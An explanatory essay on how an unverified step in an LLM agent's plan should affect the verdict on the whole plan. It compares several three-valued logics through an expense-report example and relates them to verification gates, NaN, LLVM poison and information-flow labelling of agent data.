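# How one uncertain step should propagate through a multi-step agent plan

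## Plans, steps and the "unverified" verdict

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. Agents search mailboxes, query databases, book flights and send payments. Most such jobs take several steps, and often one step is neither confirmed nor refuted while the others have clear results. Someone then has to decide what to conclude about the whole job. Logicians have worked out several incompatible answers to questions of this form since 1920, and an agent's behavior depends on which answer its programmer builds in.

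### Agents, tools and checkers

Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". In each turn of the loop, the model reads the task and the record of what has happened so far, then writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the values to pass to it (a currency service, say, with an amount and a date). The software around the model, called the agent harness, runs the request and adds the tool's response to the record. The model then writes another call or ends the job.

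A plan is the set of steps in a job and how they combine. Some steps are indispensable, some can replace others, and some apply only under a condition. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which a programmer fixes the path in advance, from agents, in which the model chooses the path as it goes. Both produce a plan that can be judged, though an agent's plan may not be complete until the job is over.

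A checker is a program or model that judges steps or whole plans. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls it a grader and describes three kinds. Code can compare strings, run tests or query a database. It is cheap and gives the same answer every time, but it rejects valid results that do not fit the expected pattern. A second language model can apply a written rubric to open-ended work, but it costs more and its answers vary between runs. Human experts set the standard for the other two, but they are slow and expensive. Some agent platforms have a built-in checker. In the platform described in Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the grader has its own context window so that the agent's choices along the way do not influence it.

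*Building effective agents* uses the word "gate" for a programmatic check between two steps that confirms the process is still on track. More generally, a gate is where a system uses a verdict to decide whether to proceed. Two systems can reach the same verdict on a plan and still act differently if one gate lets an uncertain plan through and the other holds it for a human.

### Running a step and achieving its effect

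A step can run without achieving its purpose. In an example from Anthropic's article on evaluations, an agent ends with the message "Your flight has been booked", but the job succeeded only if a reservation exists in the airline's database.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) define the distinction formally in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. They describe a tool call using four elements: the action *a*, the response *r* that the agent receives, and the states of the world before and after the action, *S* and *S′*. A tool is atomic if *r* faithfully reports the change from *S* to *S′*. Many real tools are not atomic, because the path by which an action changes the world (the "effect channel") is separate from the path by which the agent learns of the change (the "response channel"). For example, a request can time out after the server has done the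 work. A database can accept a new value but keep returning the old one for a while. A compound action can partly succeed while the server returns its usual success code.

The timeout is the hardest of these cases, and Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, explains why. Suppose that an agent sends a payment and the response never arrives. Either the payment went through or it did not, and the agent receives the same observation in both cases:

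O(committed) = O(not committed)

The safe next action differs between the two cases, however. Retrying pays the bill twice in the first case, and failing to retry leaves it unpaid in the second. A better model can guess more accurately, but no model can guarantee the right choice from that observation alone. The agent needs either more evidence, such as the result of a query to the payment ledger, or a tool that makes a repeated request harmless. Wang tested agents from three model families with and without an interface that checks the effect of an action. The check lowered the rate of incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points on average, although the benefit depended heavily on the model.

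Every step involves two claims, that the action ran and that it had its intended effect. Programmers call the second a postcondition. For example, a click can register without adding anything to the shopping basket. A checker prompt in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) includes a history that records whether each action succeeded, but still requires a check of whether the expected effects occurred.

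A step is verified (T) if the evidence confirms its effect, failed (F) if the evidence refutes it, and unverified (U) if the evidence does neither. Mansoor and colleagues' checker returns the same three verdicts, called True, False and Unknown. They consider Unknown necessary because a change may not be visible when the check runs. If a step's response is lost, the step should be marked U unless other evidence shows whether it took effect. An agent that marks it F and retries risks the double payment.

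U differs in kind from the other two. Ciucci and Dubois (2012), in *Three-valued logics for incomplete information and epistemic logic*, argue that truth and falsity belong to a proposition, whereas "unknown" describes what somebody knows about it. The payment either went through or did not, whatever the agent can find out. They write the three states of knowledge as sets of the truth values that remain possible: {1} for certainly true, {0} for certainly false and {0, 1} for unknown. In their view, people confuse a proposition's truth with knowledge of its truth because "it is true" in ordinary speech is often short for "I know that it is true", and logics that treat "unknown" as another truth value run into paradoxes as a result. The distinction matters in practice because two unverified steps may be connected in ways that the letter U does not record.

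### Four meanings of "unverified"

The letter U also covers four quite different situations. Take the payment again.

1. Nobody has looked. The payment tool returned a normal response, and no one has queried the ledger.
2. Someone looked and could not tell. The query reached a copy of the ledger that may be out of date.
3. The step has not happened yet. The payment is due to go out on Friday.
4. The step crashed, or its claim makes no sense. The tool broke down in the middle of the call, or the plan asks for payment of an invoice that names no supplier.

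Each situation needs a different remedy. The first needs a check, the second needs a better check or a human, and the third needs only waiting. In the fourth, more checking may be useless because there may be nothing coherent to check.

Engineers who test software have long kept such cases apart. The OVAL Community's *Open Vulnerability and Assessment Language* (2026), a standard for reporting security checks on computers, has four results besides true and false. "Not evaluated" records a decision not to run a test. "Unknown" means that the data the test needs are missing from the record, and "error" means that something went wrong in collecting or analysing them. "Not applicable" means that the test is invalid for the machine, such as a check of Linux packages on a Windows computer. DejaGnu, a testing framework from GNU, similarly distinguishes a test that is not yet complete (UNTESTED)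 from one whose outcome the software could not determine (UNRESOLVED). DejaGnu follows an older standard, POSIX 1003.3, which, according to GNU, requires every unresolved test to become a pass or a fail before the run counts as finished, and that usually takes a human.

Systems use these labels differently. OVAL's "unknown" covers both a file that nobody tried to examine (the first meaning above) and an item that the software could not compare (the second). *Define outcomes* documents a platform that marks work "needs_revision" when it falls short of the rubric and reserves "failed" for a rubric that does not apply to the work at all, for example because it contradicts the task description. Translating this "failed" as F would turn a case of the fourth meaning into a refutation.

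The rival logics start from different situations on the list. Jan Łukasiewicz, who published the first explicit three-valued system in 1920, was concerned with statements about a future that is still open, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic*. His third value stood for possibility, which fits the payment due on Friday. Dmitry Bochvar, writing in 1938, wanted to deal with paradoxes such as "This sentence is false". His third value means "meaningless", which fits the fourth situation, a claim that makes no sense. The survey *Multiple-valued Logics* explains that in his system, any compound with a meaningless part is also meaningless.

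Stephen Kleene, also in 1938, was thinking about computations, some of which run forever without returning a result. Kleene saw two ways to treat a larger computation containing such a part. If the whole needs a result from every part, it has no result either, and the truth tables match Bochvar's; Kleene called these connectives weak. If the whole can reach a definite value without the missing part, the tables are different, and Kleene called these connectives strong. Ciucci and Dubois therefore list Kleene under two meanings of the third value, "undefined" and "unknown". The "unknown" reading suits a step that nobody has checked or whose check was inconclusive.

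A fourth logic comes from the computer scientist John McCarthy. According to *A Logical 3-valued Semantics for Nondeterministic Choice* (2026), Kleene's logic models uncertainty that is not critical, Bochvar's models undefinedness that spreads to everything, and McCarthy's models critical errors in a sequence. For example, a faulty instruction crashes a program only if the program reaches it.

Some of the dispute over the right rule is therefore about what U means. A rule that suits a nonsensical claim may be far too harsh for a step that nobody has checked yet. Ciucci and Dubois also list a reading, "irrelevant", in which a part with the third value is ignored and the remaining parts determine the result. An agent using this reading would ignore unverified steps, so a plan could pass because nobody had checked its weakest step.

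### From plan to formula

Applying any of these logics requires writing the plan as a formula. Each letter stands for the claim that one step had its intended effect, and connectives show how the steps combine. "And" (∧) joins steps that are all necessary. "Or" (∨) joins a step to a fallback that can achieve the same result. "If" (→) expresses a branch. For example, if *e* stands for "the invoice is in a foreign currency" and *f* for "the agent converted the amount", the instruction to convert foreign invoices becomes *e* → *f*. In ordinary two-valued logic, this formula is false only when *e* is true and *f* is false, so an invoice in the home currency satisfies it without any conversion.

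A single step can have parts of its own, so how finely to divide a plan is a choice. In one of Mansoor and colleagues' tasks, an agent records an invoice in a table, and the step succeeds only if the row exists and has both the right invoice number and the right amount. A checker that looked only for the row would pass a half-finished entry. OVAL documents similarly join tests with logical operators and nest the results into trees.

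One small plan will serve as the running example. An agent has to report a business expense incurred in a foreign currency. It finds the invoice (*a*), gets the exchange rate from a main source (*b*) or from a backup source (*c*), and files a report (*d*). The invoice, a rate and the filing are all indispensable, while either source will do for the rate. The plan is therefore

*a* ∧ (*b* ∨ *c*) ∧ *d*

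The letters stand for effects, so *b* means that the main source supplied a correct rate, not just that it answered the request.

A propagation rule computes the verdict on a plan from the verdicts on its steps. The logics above do this with truth tables, which give the value of a compound for every combination of values of its parts. With two values, the meaning of "and" fixes the whole table. With three, the table has nine entries, and ordinary logic fixes only the four that do not involve U. Each of the other five could be T, F or U, which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible tables. Ciucci and Dubois reduce the number to fourteen by placing U between F and T and requiring that a higher value for one part never lower the value of the whole. This requirement forces "F and U" to be F, so it excludes Bochvar's infectious tables, which make it U.

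A formula also leaves out the order of the steps and how they depend on each other. In ordinary logic *a* ∧ *d* and *d* ∧ *a* are equivalent, but it would be odd for an agent to file a report before finding the invoice. The report also contains a figure calculated from the exchange rate, so a wrong rate would make the report wrong even if the agent filed it successfully. The formula doesn't record this dependence. Whether a propagation rule needs information about order or dependence is disputed.

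This gives five positions on how an unverified step affects a plan. The strictest uses Bochvar's tables or Kleene's weak tables, under which a single unverified step makes the whole plan unverified. Under Kleene's strong tables, an unverified step does this only if its actual result could change the plan's outcome. In McCarthy's logic, the verdict depends on the order of the steps, because evaluation runs from left to right and may stop before it reaches the unverified one. Łukasiewicz's logic gives an unverified step an intermediate degree of truth and differs from Kleene's in how it treats "if". The last position abandons truth tables for this purpose and holds that doubt should pass from a step to the later steps that use its result.

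## The truth tables applied to one plan

Strong Kleene, weak Kleene and McCarthy logic treat "not" the same way. The negation of an unverified claim is also unverified, because someone who cannot tell whether a payment went through also cannot tell whether it failed to go through.

| *x* | ¬*x* |
|---|---|
| T | F |
| U | U |
| F | T |

"And" and "or" need nine rows each, because the order of the parts matters in McCarthy's logic. In the table below, *x* is the part that comes first.

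| *x* | *y* | *x* ∧ *y*, strong Kleene | *x* ∧ *y*, weak Kleene | *x* ∧ *y*, McCarthy | *x* ∨ *y*, strong Kleene | *x* ∨ *y*, weak Kleene | *x* ∨ *y*, McCarthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T | T | T | T | T |
| T | U | U | U | U | T | U | T |
| T | F | F | F | F | T | T | T |
| U | T | U | U | U | T | U | U |
| U | U | U | U | U | U | U | U |
| U | F | F | U | U | U | U | U |
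| F | T | F | F | F | T | T | T |
| F | U | F | U | F | U | U | U |
| F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F |

The logics disagree about "and" only when one part has failed and the other is unverified, and about "or" only when one part is verified and the other is unverified.

The weak tables require a result from both parts. The Open Logic Project's *Kleene logics* compares the strong tables to a computer that evaluates both parts in parallel and stops as soon as one part of an "and" returns F or one part of an "or" returns T. If T is 1, U is ½ and F is 0, the strong tables make "and" the minimum of the two values, "or" the maximum and "not" 1 − *x*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A chain of necessary steps therefore takes the lowest verdict of any step, however long the chain is.

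McCarthy (1960), in *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I*, defined the connectives using "if … then … otherwise". *x* ∧ *y* means "if *x* then *y*, otherwise F", and *x* ∨ *y* means "if *x* then T, otherwise *y*". Evaluation starts with *x*. If *x* is F, *x* ∧ *y* is F and the computer doesn't evaluate *y*. If *x* has no value (U), evaluation never reaches *y*, so U ∧ F is U although F ∧ U is F. Bergstra and Ponse (2023), in *Conditional logic as a short-circuit logic*, showed that McCarthy's logic becomes Bochvar's if both parts are always evaluated.

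Bochvar's internal tables are the weak Kleene tables. He added an assertion operator, "it is true that", which turns U into F. Łukasiewicz's tables for "not", "and" and "or" are the strong Kleene tables, but his conditional is different. *Truth Set Algebra* (2022), a study of which connectives can define which others, therefore uses one table for "and", one for "or" and two alternative tables for "if".

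### Three outcomes of the invoice plan

The running example is *a* ∧ (*b* ∨ *c*) ∧ *d*: find the invoice, get an exchange rate from the main source or the backup, and file the report. The rules give these verdicts in three situations.

| Situation | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Strong Kleene | Weak Kleene | McCarthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the backup rate is confirmed | T | U | T | T | T | U | U if *b* comes first, T if *c* does |
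| The invoice is wrong | F | U | F | T | F | U | F |
| Neither rate is confirmed | T | U | F | T | U | U | U |

Suppose first that the main source returned a rate of uncertain date, while a checker confirmed the rate from the backup. Under strong Kleene, *b* ∨ *c* is U ∨ T, which is T, so the whole plan is T ∧ T ∧ T, which is T. Under weak Kleene, U ∨ T is U, so the whole plan is U. Under McCarthy's logic, the result depends on which source the agent tries first. The plan is unverified if the agent starts with the main source, because evaluation stops there, but verified if it starts with the backup, because evaluation never reaches the main source.

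The strong Kleene verdict is safe only if the agent calculated the report's figure from the confirmed rate, and the formula does not record whether it did.

Weak Kleene can also leave a plan unverified even when nothing goes wrong, depending on how the harness records a step the agent didn't need. Suppose the main source supplies a confirmed rate and the agent never calls the backup. If the harness records U for the backup, the plan is unverified. If it records F because the backup supplied no rate, the plan is verified.

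In the second situation, the agent picked up the wrong invoice and the backup rate was wrong, but the report went through. Strong Kleene first gives U ∨ F = U for the rate, and then F ∧ U = F. McCarthy's logic reaches F at the first step. If the programmer had written the rate before the invoice, as (*b* ∨ *c*) ∧ *a* ∧ *d*, McCarthy's logic would have given U. Weak Kleene gives U in either order, even though the plan fails whatever is discovered about the main source.

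In the third situation, the plan's outcome depends on whether the main source's rate is correct. If it is, every necessary part of the plan has succeeded. If it isn't, the agent has no valid rate and the plan has failed. All three rules return U, and a definite verdict would be a guess.

Four steps with three possible verdicts each give 81 combinations. These are the totals for all of them, with the steps evaluated in the order written.

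| Rule | Plan verified | Plan failed | Plan unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Kleene | 5 | 49 | 27 |
| McCarthy | 4 | 34 | 43 |
| Weak Kleene | 3 | 13 | 65 |

Weak Kleene gives a definite result only in the 16 combinations that contain no U. Strong Kleene gives the same results there and definite results in 38 more. In 36 of those 38, the plan has failed under strong Kleene and is unverified under weak Kleene. In the other two, the invoice, the filing and one exchange rate are verified and the other rate is unverified, so the plan is verified under strong Kleene and unverified under weak Kleene. A gate that proceeds only on T behaves differently under the two rules only in those two combinations.

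### Chains and fallbacks

The same pattern holds for a plan with any number of steps that are all necessary, *s*₁ ∧ *s*₂ ∧ … ∧ *s*ₙ. If no step is U, strong and weak Kleene both follow ordinary logic. If at least one step is U and none is F, both return U. If at least one step is U and at least one is F, strong Kleene returns F but weak Kleene returns U.

To count these cases, start with all 3ⁿ assignments of verdicts to steps. Subtract the 2ⁿ assignments without an F and the 2ⁿ without a U. This subtracts the assignment in which every step is verified twice, so add 1 back:

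3ⁿ − 2ⁿ − 2ⁿ + 1 = 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1

For two steps the result is 2, which matches the two rows of the table where the "and" columns for strong and weak Kleene differ. For five steps it is 243 − 64 + 1 = 180, or 74% of all assignments. McCarthy's rule agrees with strong Kleene in exactly half of the cases where strong and weak Kleene differ. Under this rule, the first step that is not verified determines the chain's verdict, and swapping F and U throughout pairs each of these cases where that step is F with one where it is U.

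For a plain chain, a gate that proceeds only on T behaves the same under strong and weak Kleene. In all 180 disagreements, one gives F and the other gives U, and the gate stops on both. A developer can therefore use either set of tables if the agent performs a fixed sequence of necessary steps and the only decision is whether to release the result.

For *n* fallbacks joined by "or", the two rules disagree when at least one fallback is verified and at least one is unverified. They disagree in as many cases as they do for "and", because exchanging T and F throughout turns one table into the other. With "or", however, strong Kleene returns T whenever the rules disagree, while weak Kleene returns U, so the gate opens under strong Kleene and stays shut under weak Kleene.

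In *A Logic for a Critical Attitude?*, Boem and Bonzio (2022) point to the property behind this result, which is that absorption fails in weak Kleene logic. Absorption is the law of ordinary logic that *x* ∧ (*x* ∨ *y*) always has the same value as *x*. In weak Kleene logic, if *x* is T and *y* is U, the whole expression is U. For an agent, this means adding a backup to a step that has already succeeded can turn a verified plan into an unverified one.

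The counts give every assignment equal weight, whereas in a useful agent most steps succeed. Suppose that each step fails with probability *f* and stays unverified with probability *u*, independently of the others. The probability that the two rules disagree about a chain is then

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ − (1 − *u*)ⁿ + (1 − *f* − *u*)ⁿ

With *f* = 5%, *u* = 10% and five steps, the rules disagree about 8% of the time, far below the 74% from the bare count. For fallbacks, the probability of success replaces *f*. If that probability is 85%, the rules disagree 41% of the time for five fallbacks and 17% of the time for a pair, such as the two exchange-rate sources. Real steps are seldom independent (one network fault can affect both sources), so these figures only illustrate the difference in scale. Still, they suggest that the choice of tables deserves most attention where a plan has fallbacks.

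Negating a chain can make strong and weak Kleene disagree again about whether the agent should proceed. For example, to avoid paying an expense twice, a plan might let the agent file unless a colleague has already reported the expense (*p*) and the company has already paid it (*q*). The condition for filing is ¬(*p* ∧ *q*). If a search confirms that nobody has reported the expense, but the payment records are unavailable, *p* is F and *q* is U. Under strong Kleene, *p* ∧ *q* is F, its negation is T, and the agent files. Under weak Kleene, both are U, and the agent waits. The gate still opens only on T, but the negation of a chain behaves like a set of fallbacks.

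### Abandoning the plan or paying for another check

Even when a gate holds a plan back under either rule, F and U can lead to different next actions. F is a reason to abandon or repair the plan, while U is a reason to look for more evidence, which may take money or a person's time.

When the invoice is wrong, a system that follows weak Kleene and orders a check after every U will check the main exchange-rate source, even though the plan has failed whatever the check finds. The waste grows with the number of unverified steps. Suppose a chain of five steps has one failed, three unverified and one verified, and a human review costs $10 per step. The weak rule can require $30 of reviews before it returns the F that strong Kleene returns at once. The developer could have the system look for failed steps before it orders any reviews, but that amounts to adding the strong table for "and" by hand.

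*VReAct* (2026), a design for checking the plans and answers of LLM agents, saves work in a similar way. It first runs eleven checks in ordinary code to find defects such as duplicate subtasks, references to steps that do not exist and calls to missing tools. A language model then judges whether the steps would answer the question if each succeeded. The code checks run first because they are cheaper, and the system calls the model only where they cannot decide. This order saves money only if a definite failure can end the process while other questions remain open.

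Unverified steps can still matter after a plan is marked F. If the agent finds the right invoice and corrects the report, the plan changes from F to U, and the main exchange-rate source becomes worth checking. The strong verdict therefore suggests fixing the known failure first and checking the uncertain step afterwards. A plan marked F can also contain steps that didn't fail. An agent that responds to F by running the whole plan again may repeat a payment whose status is U, as in Wang's timeout example.

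The choice of propagation rule can also change an agent's reported success rate when unverified plans are left out of the calculation. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) used language models to translate plans into a formal notation for NuSMV, a program that checks whether a system satisfies a stated property. Each result was valid, invalid or unknown. The study left the unknown results out of its accuracy figures and reported them separately, noting that their treatment can change the figures significantly. Suppose that 60 of 100 plans are verified under both rules, 20 have failed under both, and 20 contain a failed step and an unverified one. Strong Kleene marks the last 20 as failed, so the success rate is 60 out of 100. Weak Kleene marks them as unverified, and if the evaluator leaves them out, the rate rises to 60 out of 80, or 75%.

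### The information order and monotone rules

So far we have compared verdicts at a single moment. But agents also receive evidence late, for example when a slow ledger updates or a human answers a query. Whether a verdict still holds after that evidence arrives depends on a property that logicians define using an ordering.

The information order places U below T and below F, and places neither T nor F above the other:

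U < T and U < F

Moving up the information order means learning something. *Well-founded and Stable Semantics of Logic Programs with Aggregates* calls it the precision order, sometimes known as the knowledge order, and distinguishes it from the truth order, in which F < U < T. Ciucci and Dubois used the truth order when they reduced the possible tables for "and" to fourteen and excluded Bochvar's, which the information order does not exclude.

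Da Ré, Szmuc and colleagues (2023), in *On three-valued presentations of classical logic*, give the definition of monotone that matters here. Let *R* be a propagation rule, and let *v* and *w* be two assignments of verdicts to the steps of a plan. The rule is monotone if

*v*ᵢ ≤ *w*ᵢ for every step *i* implies *R*(*v*) ≤ *R*(*w*)

where ≤ means "below or equal to" in the information order. In words, resolving an unverified step may turn a U for the plan into T or F, but it can never change a T or an F that the rule has already given.

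For example, strong Kleene returns T for the plan with a confirmed backup rate while the main source is still unverified. The plan remains T whether a later check confirms or refutes the main source, because the backup rate is already confirmed.

A rule that skips unverified steps is not monotone. When the invoice and a rate are verified but nobody has confirmed the filing, the rule returns T for the plan. If the agent then learns that the filing failed, the verdict changes to F, perhaps after the agent has told the employee that the money is on its way. A rule that counts every unverified step as failed is not monotone either, because the plan starts as F and becomes T when the confirmation arrives.

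Da Ré and colleagues list strong Kleene, weak Kleene and McCarthy's tables as monotone. Of the 243 possible tables for "and" that agree with ordinary logic on T and F, only four are monotone: these three and a mirrored version of McCarthy's that evaluates from right to left. Of the four, strong Kleene's gives T or F most often. Monotonicity also carries over from single connectives to whole plans. *Metastability-Containing Turing Machines* (2026) applies strong Kleene logic to electronic circuits whose inputs may be stuck between 0 and 1, and notes that every circuit built from monotone "and", "or" and "not" components computes a monotone function. A plan formula has the same structure, with steps in place of input signals.

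Monotonicity guarantees only that a verdict of T or F will stand when steps marked uncertain are resolved. If a checker marks the backup rate T and someone later finds that it was wrong, the step changes from T to F. That change is not a move up the information order, so even a monotone rule may have to reverse its verdict on the plan.

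## The view that one unverified step leaves the whole plan unverified

Weak Kleene logic assigns a plan T or F only if every step already has T or F, which makes it the most cautious of the monotone rules. Philosophers have defended this rule on several grounds since 1938, mostly without computers in mind, and those grounds don't all apply equally well to agents.

### From meaningless sentences to doubtful theories

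Bochvar, in *Two Papers on Partial Predicate Calculus* (1972), an English translation of articles from 1938 and 1943, takes it as obvious that a compound is meaningless if any of its parts is. If an invoice names no supplier, for example, the instruction to pay it is meaningless, and the agent cannot carry out the whole plan even if its search for the invoice succeeds.

The rule also gave Bochvar a way to handle paradoxes. U is the only value that negation leaves unchanged, so a sentence with the same value as its own negation, such as "This sentence is false", must be meaningless. A serious drawback is that one meaningless letter makes the whole formula meaningless, so no law of ordinary logic holds in every case, not even "*x* or not *x*".

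Kleene reached the same tables using a third value for predicates that are only partly defined, rather than for nonsense (*Introduction to Metamathematics*, 1952, section 64, as reported by Boem and Bonzio). For example, "the average price per item is below $50" has no value for an invoice with no items.

Sören Halldén used these tables in *The Logic of Nonsense* (1949) but changed what counts as a valid inference. As Szmuc and Ferguson explain in *Meaningless Divisions*, an inference is valid for Bochvar if true premises guarantee a true conclusion, and for Halldén if premises that are not false guarantee a conclusion that is not false. Halldén's definition restores the laws of ordinary logic but makes some familiar inferences invalid, including "*x* and *y*, therefore *x*". If *x* is F and *y* is U, the premise *x* ∧ *y* is U, and so not false, but the conclusion *x* is false.

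That loss would be dangerous in an agent. A gate that follows Halldén stops only on F. If the agent has the wrong invoice and nobody has confirmed the exchange rate, the weak tables give U for the plan, and the gate lets through a plan that has certainly failed. This happens in 36 of the 81 combinations counted earlier. The weak tables are therefore safe only with a gate that also stops on U.

Szmuc and Ferguson also describe an argument from verification by Leonard Goddard and Richard Routley, who called the infectious rule the Principle of Component Homogeneity. Goddard and Routley argued that observation can settle "P and Q" only if it can settle both P and Q. This is half right for a plan, because confirming that two steps both worked requires confirming each of them, but showing that one failed is enough to show that they didn't both work. Goddard and Routley had in mind sentences that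 no observation could ever settle, such as "The Absolute is green", rather than claims that nobody has checked yet.

Beall (2016), in *Off-Topic*, reads U as "off-topic" instead of meaningless, T as "true and on-topic", and F as "false and on-topic". He notes a common worry about Bochvar's version. Connectives join meaningful sentences, so it is unclear whether a meaningless one can be part of a compound at all. (An engineer might likewise want the harness to reject a payment to nobody before the plan runs, instead of evaluating it to U.) On Beall's reading, a compound is about everything its parts are about, so one off-topic part makes the whole compound off-topic. Beall repeats a slogan often attributed to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, that "a jot of rat's dung" spoils the soup. For example, "Grass is green or Brexit happened" has a true part, but it does not belong in a theory of grass.

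In an agent system, the closest equivalent to a topic is a checker's scope. A checker that can see only the expense accounts cannot approve a plan that also changes the payroll, even if the expense steps are perfect. A checker with access to both systems could, so this U is relative to the checker, whereas Beall treats being off-topic as absolute. Ciuni (2024), in *Weak Kleene Logic and Topic-Sensitive Logics*, argues that weak Kleene logic does not adequately meet even Beall's own motivations.

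Boem and Bonzio's reading of U as "uncertain" is closer to the agent's situation. They start from the Duhem–Quine thesis, which holds that an experiment tests a whole network of hypotheses, so a bad result does not show which one is at fault. They conclude that scientists who doubt part of a theory can reasonably doubt all of it. An end-to-end test of an agent has the same limitation, because a wrong total in the expense report does not show whether the error came from the invoice, the rate or the filing.

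They acknowledge that under their logic a theory with a false part can count as uncertain instead of false, which is awkward. They also say the logic describes how scientists behave, not how they should. Their main example is quantum mechanics, which physicists developed and applied for decades before Alain Aspect's 1982 experiments confirmed the entanglement of distant particles, one of its most disputed predictions. Scientists may well go on using a theory they judge uncertain, but an agent about to send money has less freedom to act on an uncertain plan.

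### Damage that nobody saw

The best argument for applying the rule to agents is that a step that goes wrong can have unintended effects, while a plan formula records only whether each step had its intended effect. An unchecked step may have changed the files, records or accounts that every later step works on. This argument does not depend on meaning or topic.

Suppose both exchange-rate tools write to the same field of a draft report. The main source times out, so the agent calls the backup. A checker reads the field, finds the correct rate and marks the backup T. Then the delayed request to the main source goes through and overwrites the field with last month's rate. The agent files the report, and a checker confirms that it arrived. The verdicts are *a* = T, *b* = U, *c* = T and *d* = T. Strong Kleene returns T for the plan, although the company is about to reimburse the wrong amount.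 Weak Kleene returns U, which gives a human a reason to look at the main source.

The strong table for "or" is safe here only if a failed alternative does no harm. That is a fair assumption for a tool that only returns a number, but not for one that can write to the draft. Any check made while an unverified write is outstanding can go out of date, even if the checker rereads the field just before the filing, as a defender of the strong table might propose. We therefore can't give a later step a lasting T on its own if the unverified step can still change what the later step relies on.

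This argument supports some entries in the weak tables better than others. If a checker refutes a step after an unseen change, the refutation may rest on corrupted data, so U is a reasonable verdict. But if a checker found that the agent had the wrong invoice before the doubtful step began, the plan has failed whatever happened later. A doubtful step can only damage the steps after it, but weak Kleene still returns U here because its tables ignore the order of steps.

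### The assertion operator as a gate

A verdict of U leaves open whether a system should proceed. Bochvar's assertion operator, ⊢, turns that verdict into a yes or a no. Bochvar distinguished the "internal" statement *x* from the "external" statement that *x* is true. He argued that if *x* is meaningless, "*x* is true" is false rather than meaningless.

| *x* | ⊢*x*: "*x* is true" | "*x* is false" | "*x* is not true" | "*x* is meaningless" |
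|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | F | F | F |
| U | F | F | T | T |
| F | F | T | T | F |

If we read "true" as "confirmed", ⊢ describes a gate that accepts only confirmed steps, so it opens for T and stays shut for U and F. External statements never take the value U, so U stops spreading wherever the operator appears.

Its position in the formula matters. A developer can apply it once, to the verdict on the whole invoice plan:

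⊢(*a* ∧ (*b* ∨ *c*) ∧ *d*)

If only the backup rate is confirmed, the weak tables give U inside the brackets, the operator turns U into F, and the gate stays shut. Alternatively, the developer can apply it to each step:

⊢*a* ∧ (⊢*b* ∨ ⊢*c*) ∧ ⊢*d*

The unverified main source now counts as F, the confirmed backup counts as T, and the gate opens. This is Bochvar's external "or", which is true whenever at least one part is true, so his own system has a connective that allows for fallbacks. The step-by-step gate opens for the same five combinations of verdicts that make strong Kleene "or" return T. The match holds for every plan built only from "and" and "or", because changing U to F never affects whether a minimum or maximum reaches T.

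Putting ⊢ on the wrong side of a negation can make an agent act when it should wait, and the two versions look almost identical in code. Let *q* be "the company has already paid this invoice", and suppose that the agent may pay only if *q* is false. The payment records are unavailable, so *q* is U. The condition ⊢¬*q* means "someone has confirmed that the company has not paid". It is F, so the agent waits. The condition ¬⊢*q* means "nobody has confirmed that the company has paid". It is T, so the agent may pay a second time.

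The operator also treats refuted and unchecked steps the same way. This is harmless in a gate, which can query again, but the stored record of a plan should keep the original verdicts.

### NaN, poison and labelled data

Programmers have worked for decades with values that spread through a calculation. The most familiar is NaN ("not a number"), the result that the IEEE 754 floating-point standard specifies for operations such as 0 ÷ 0. Adding to NaN, multiplying it or taking its square root gives NaN again. If one entry in a column is NaN, the total is NaN too, so an accountant who sees it knows that something went wrong, but not where.

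The standard and common mathematical libraries make exceptions. The usual power function returns 1 for any number raised to the power 0, even NaN, because the answer does not depend on that number. This follows strong Kleene reasoning within an otherwise infectious system. The 2019 version of the standard also provides two operations for taking the smaller of two numbers. "minimum" returns NaN if either input is NaN, while "minimumNumber" ignores the NaN and returns the other input. If an agent compares two price quotes, its developer has to choose between these operations according to whether a missing quote matters.

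Comparisons stop NaN from propagating in much the same way as the assertion operator stops U. "NaN is at most 500" is false, and so is "NaN is greater than 500". A payment program that pays only if the amount is at most $500 will therefore reject an amount of NaN, but one that pays unless the amount is greater than $500 will accept it. The same hazard arises with ⊢¬*q* and ¬⊢*q*.

LLVM, which many compilers are built on, has a similar mechanism called poison. Some instructions come with a guarantee, for example that an addition will not overflow, or exceed the largest number that fits. If the addition does overflow, its result is poison, and most instructions that use a poison value also return poison. By design, the program does not stop immediately, which lets the compiler move an addition earlier in the program, where it might overflow, as long as nothing important uses the bad result.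 But if the program reaches a branch whose condition is poison, its behaviour is undefined, meaning anything may happen.

LLVM has two forms of "and" that treat poison differently. The ordinary instruction follows the weak table, so "false and poison" is poison. The "select" instruction, which picks one of two values according to a condition, can express an "and" that returns false without using the poisoned part. The "freeze" instruction stops the spread by replacing a poison value with an arbitrary ordinary value that is the same in every later use of the result.

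For an agent, freezing would mean choosing a rate, using it everywhere and no longer treating it as doubtful. The report would be consistent, but the rate could still be wrong. Bochvar's operator avoids this risk by turning uncertainty into a refusal. Freezing suits steps where any consistent choice will do, such as picking a reference number for a draft, but not steps where the value must be correct.

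*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents. Its planner, FIDES, leaves the data intact and attaches labels that record whether the data come from a trusted source and who may read them. Combining trusted with untrusted data gives untrusted data, just as combining T with U gives U in the weak tables. Similarly, if a text draws on two documents, only people who may read both documents may read the text.

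FIDES gives a tool's result the combined label of the call, the values passed to the tool and all the stored data the tool may read. It puts the same label on any stored data the tool may write to and leaves the labels on other stored data unchanged.

The language model is harder to handle because nobody can say precisely which parts of its input shaped its reply. A basic planner therefore gives the reply the combined label of the whole conversation. Once the model has read one untrusted email, every tool call it writes afterward counts as untrusted, and a policy that allows only trusted calls to take consequential actions will block any that remain in the job.

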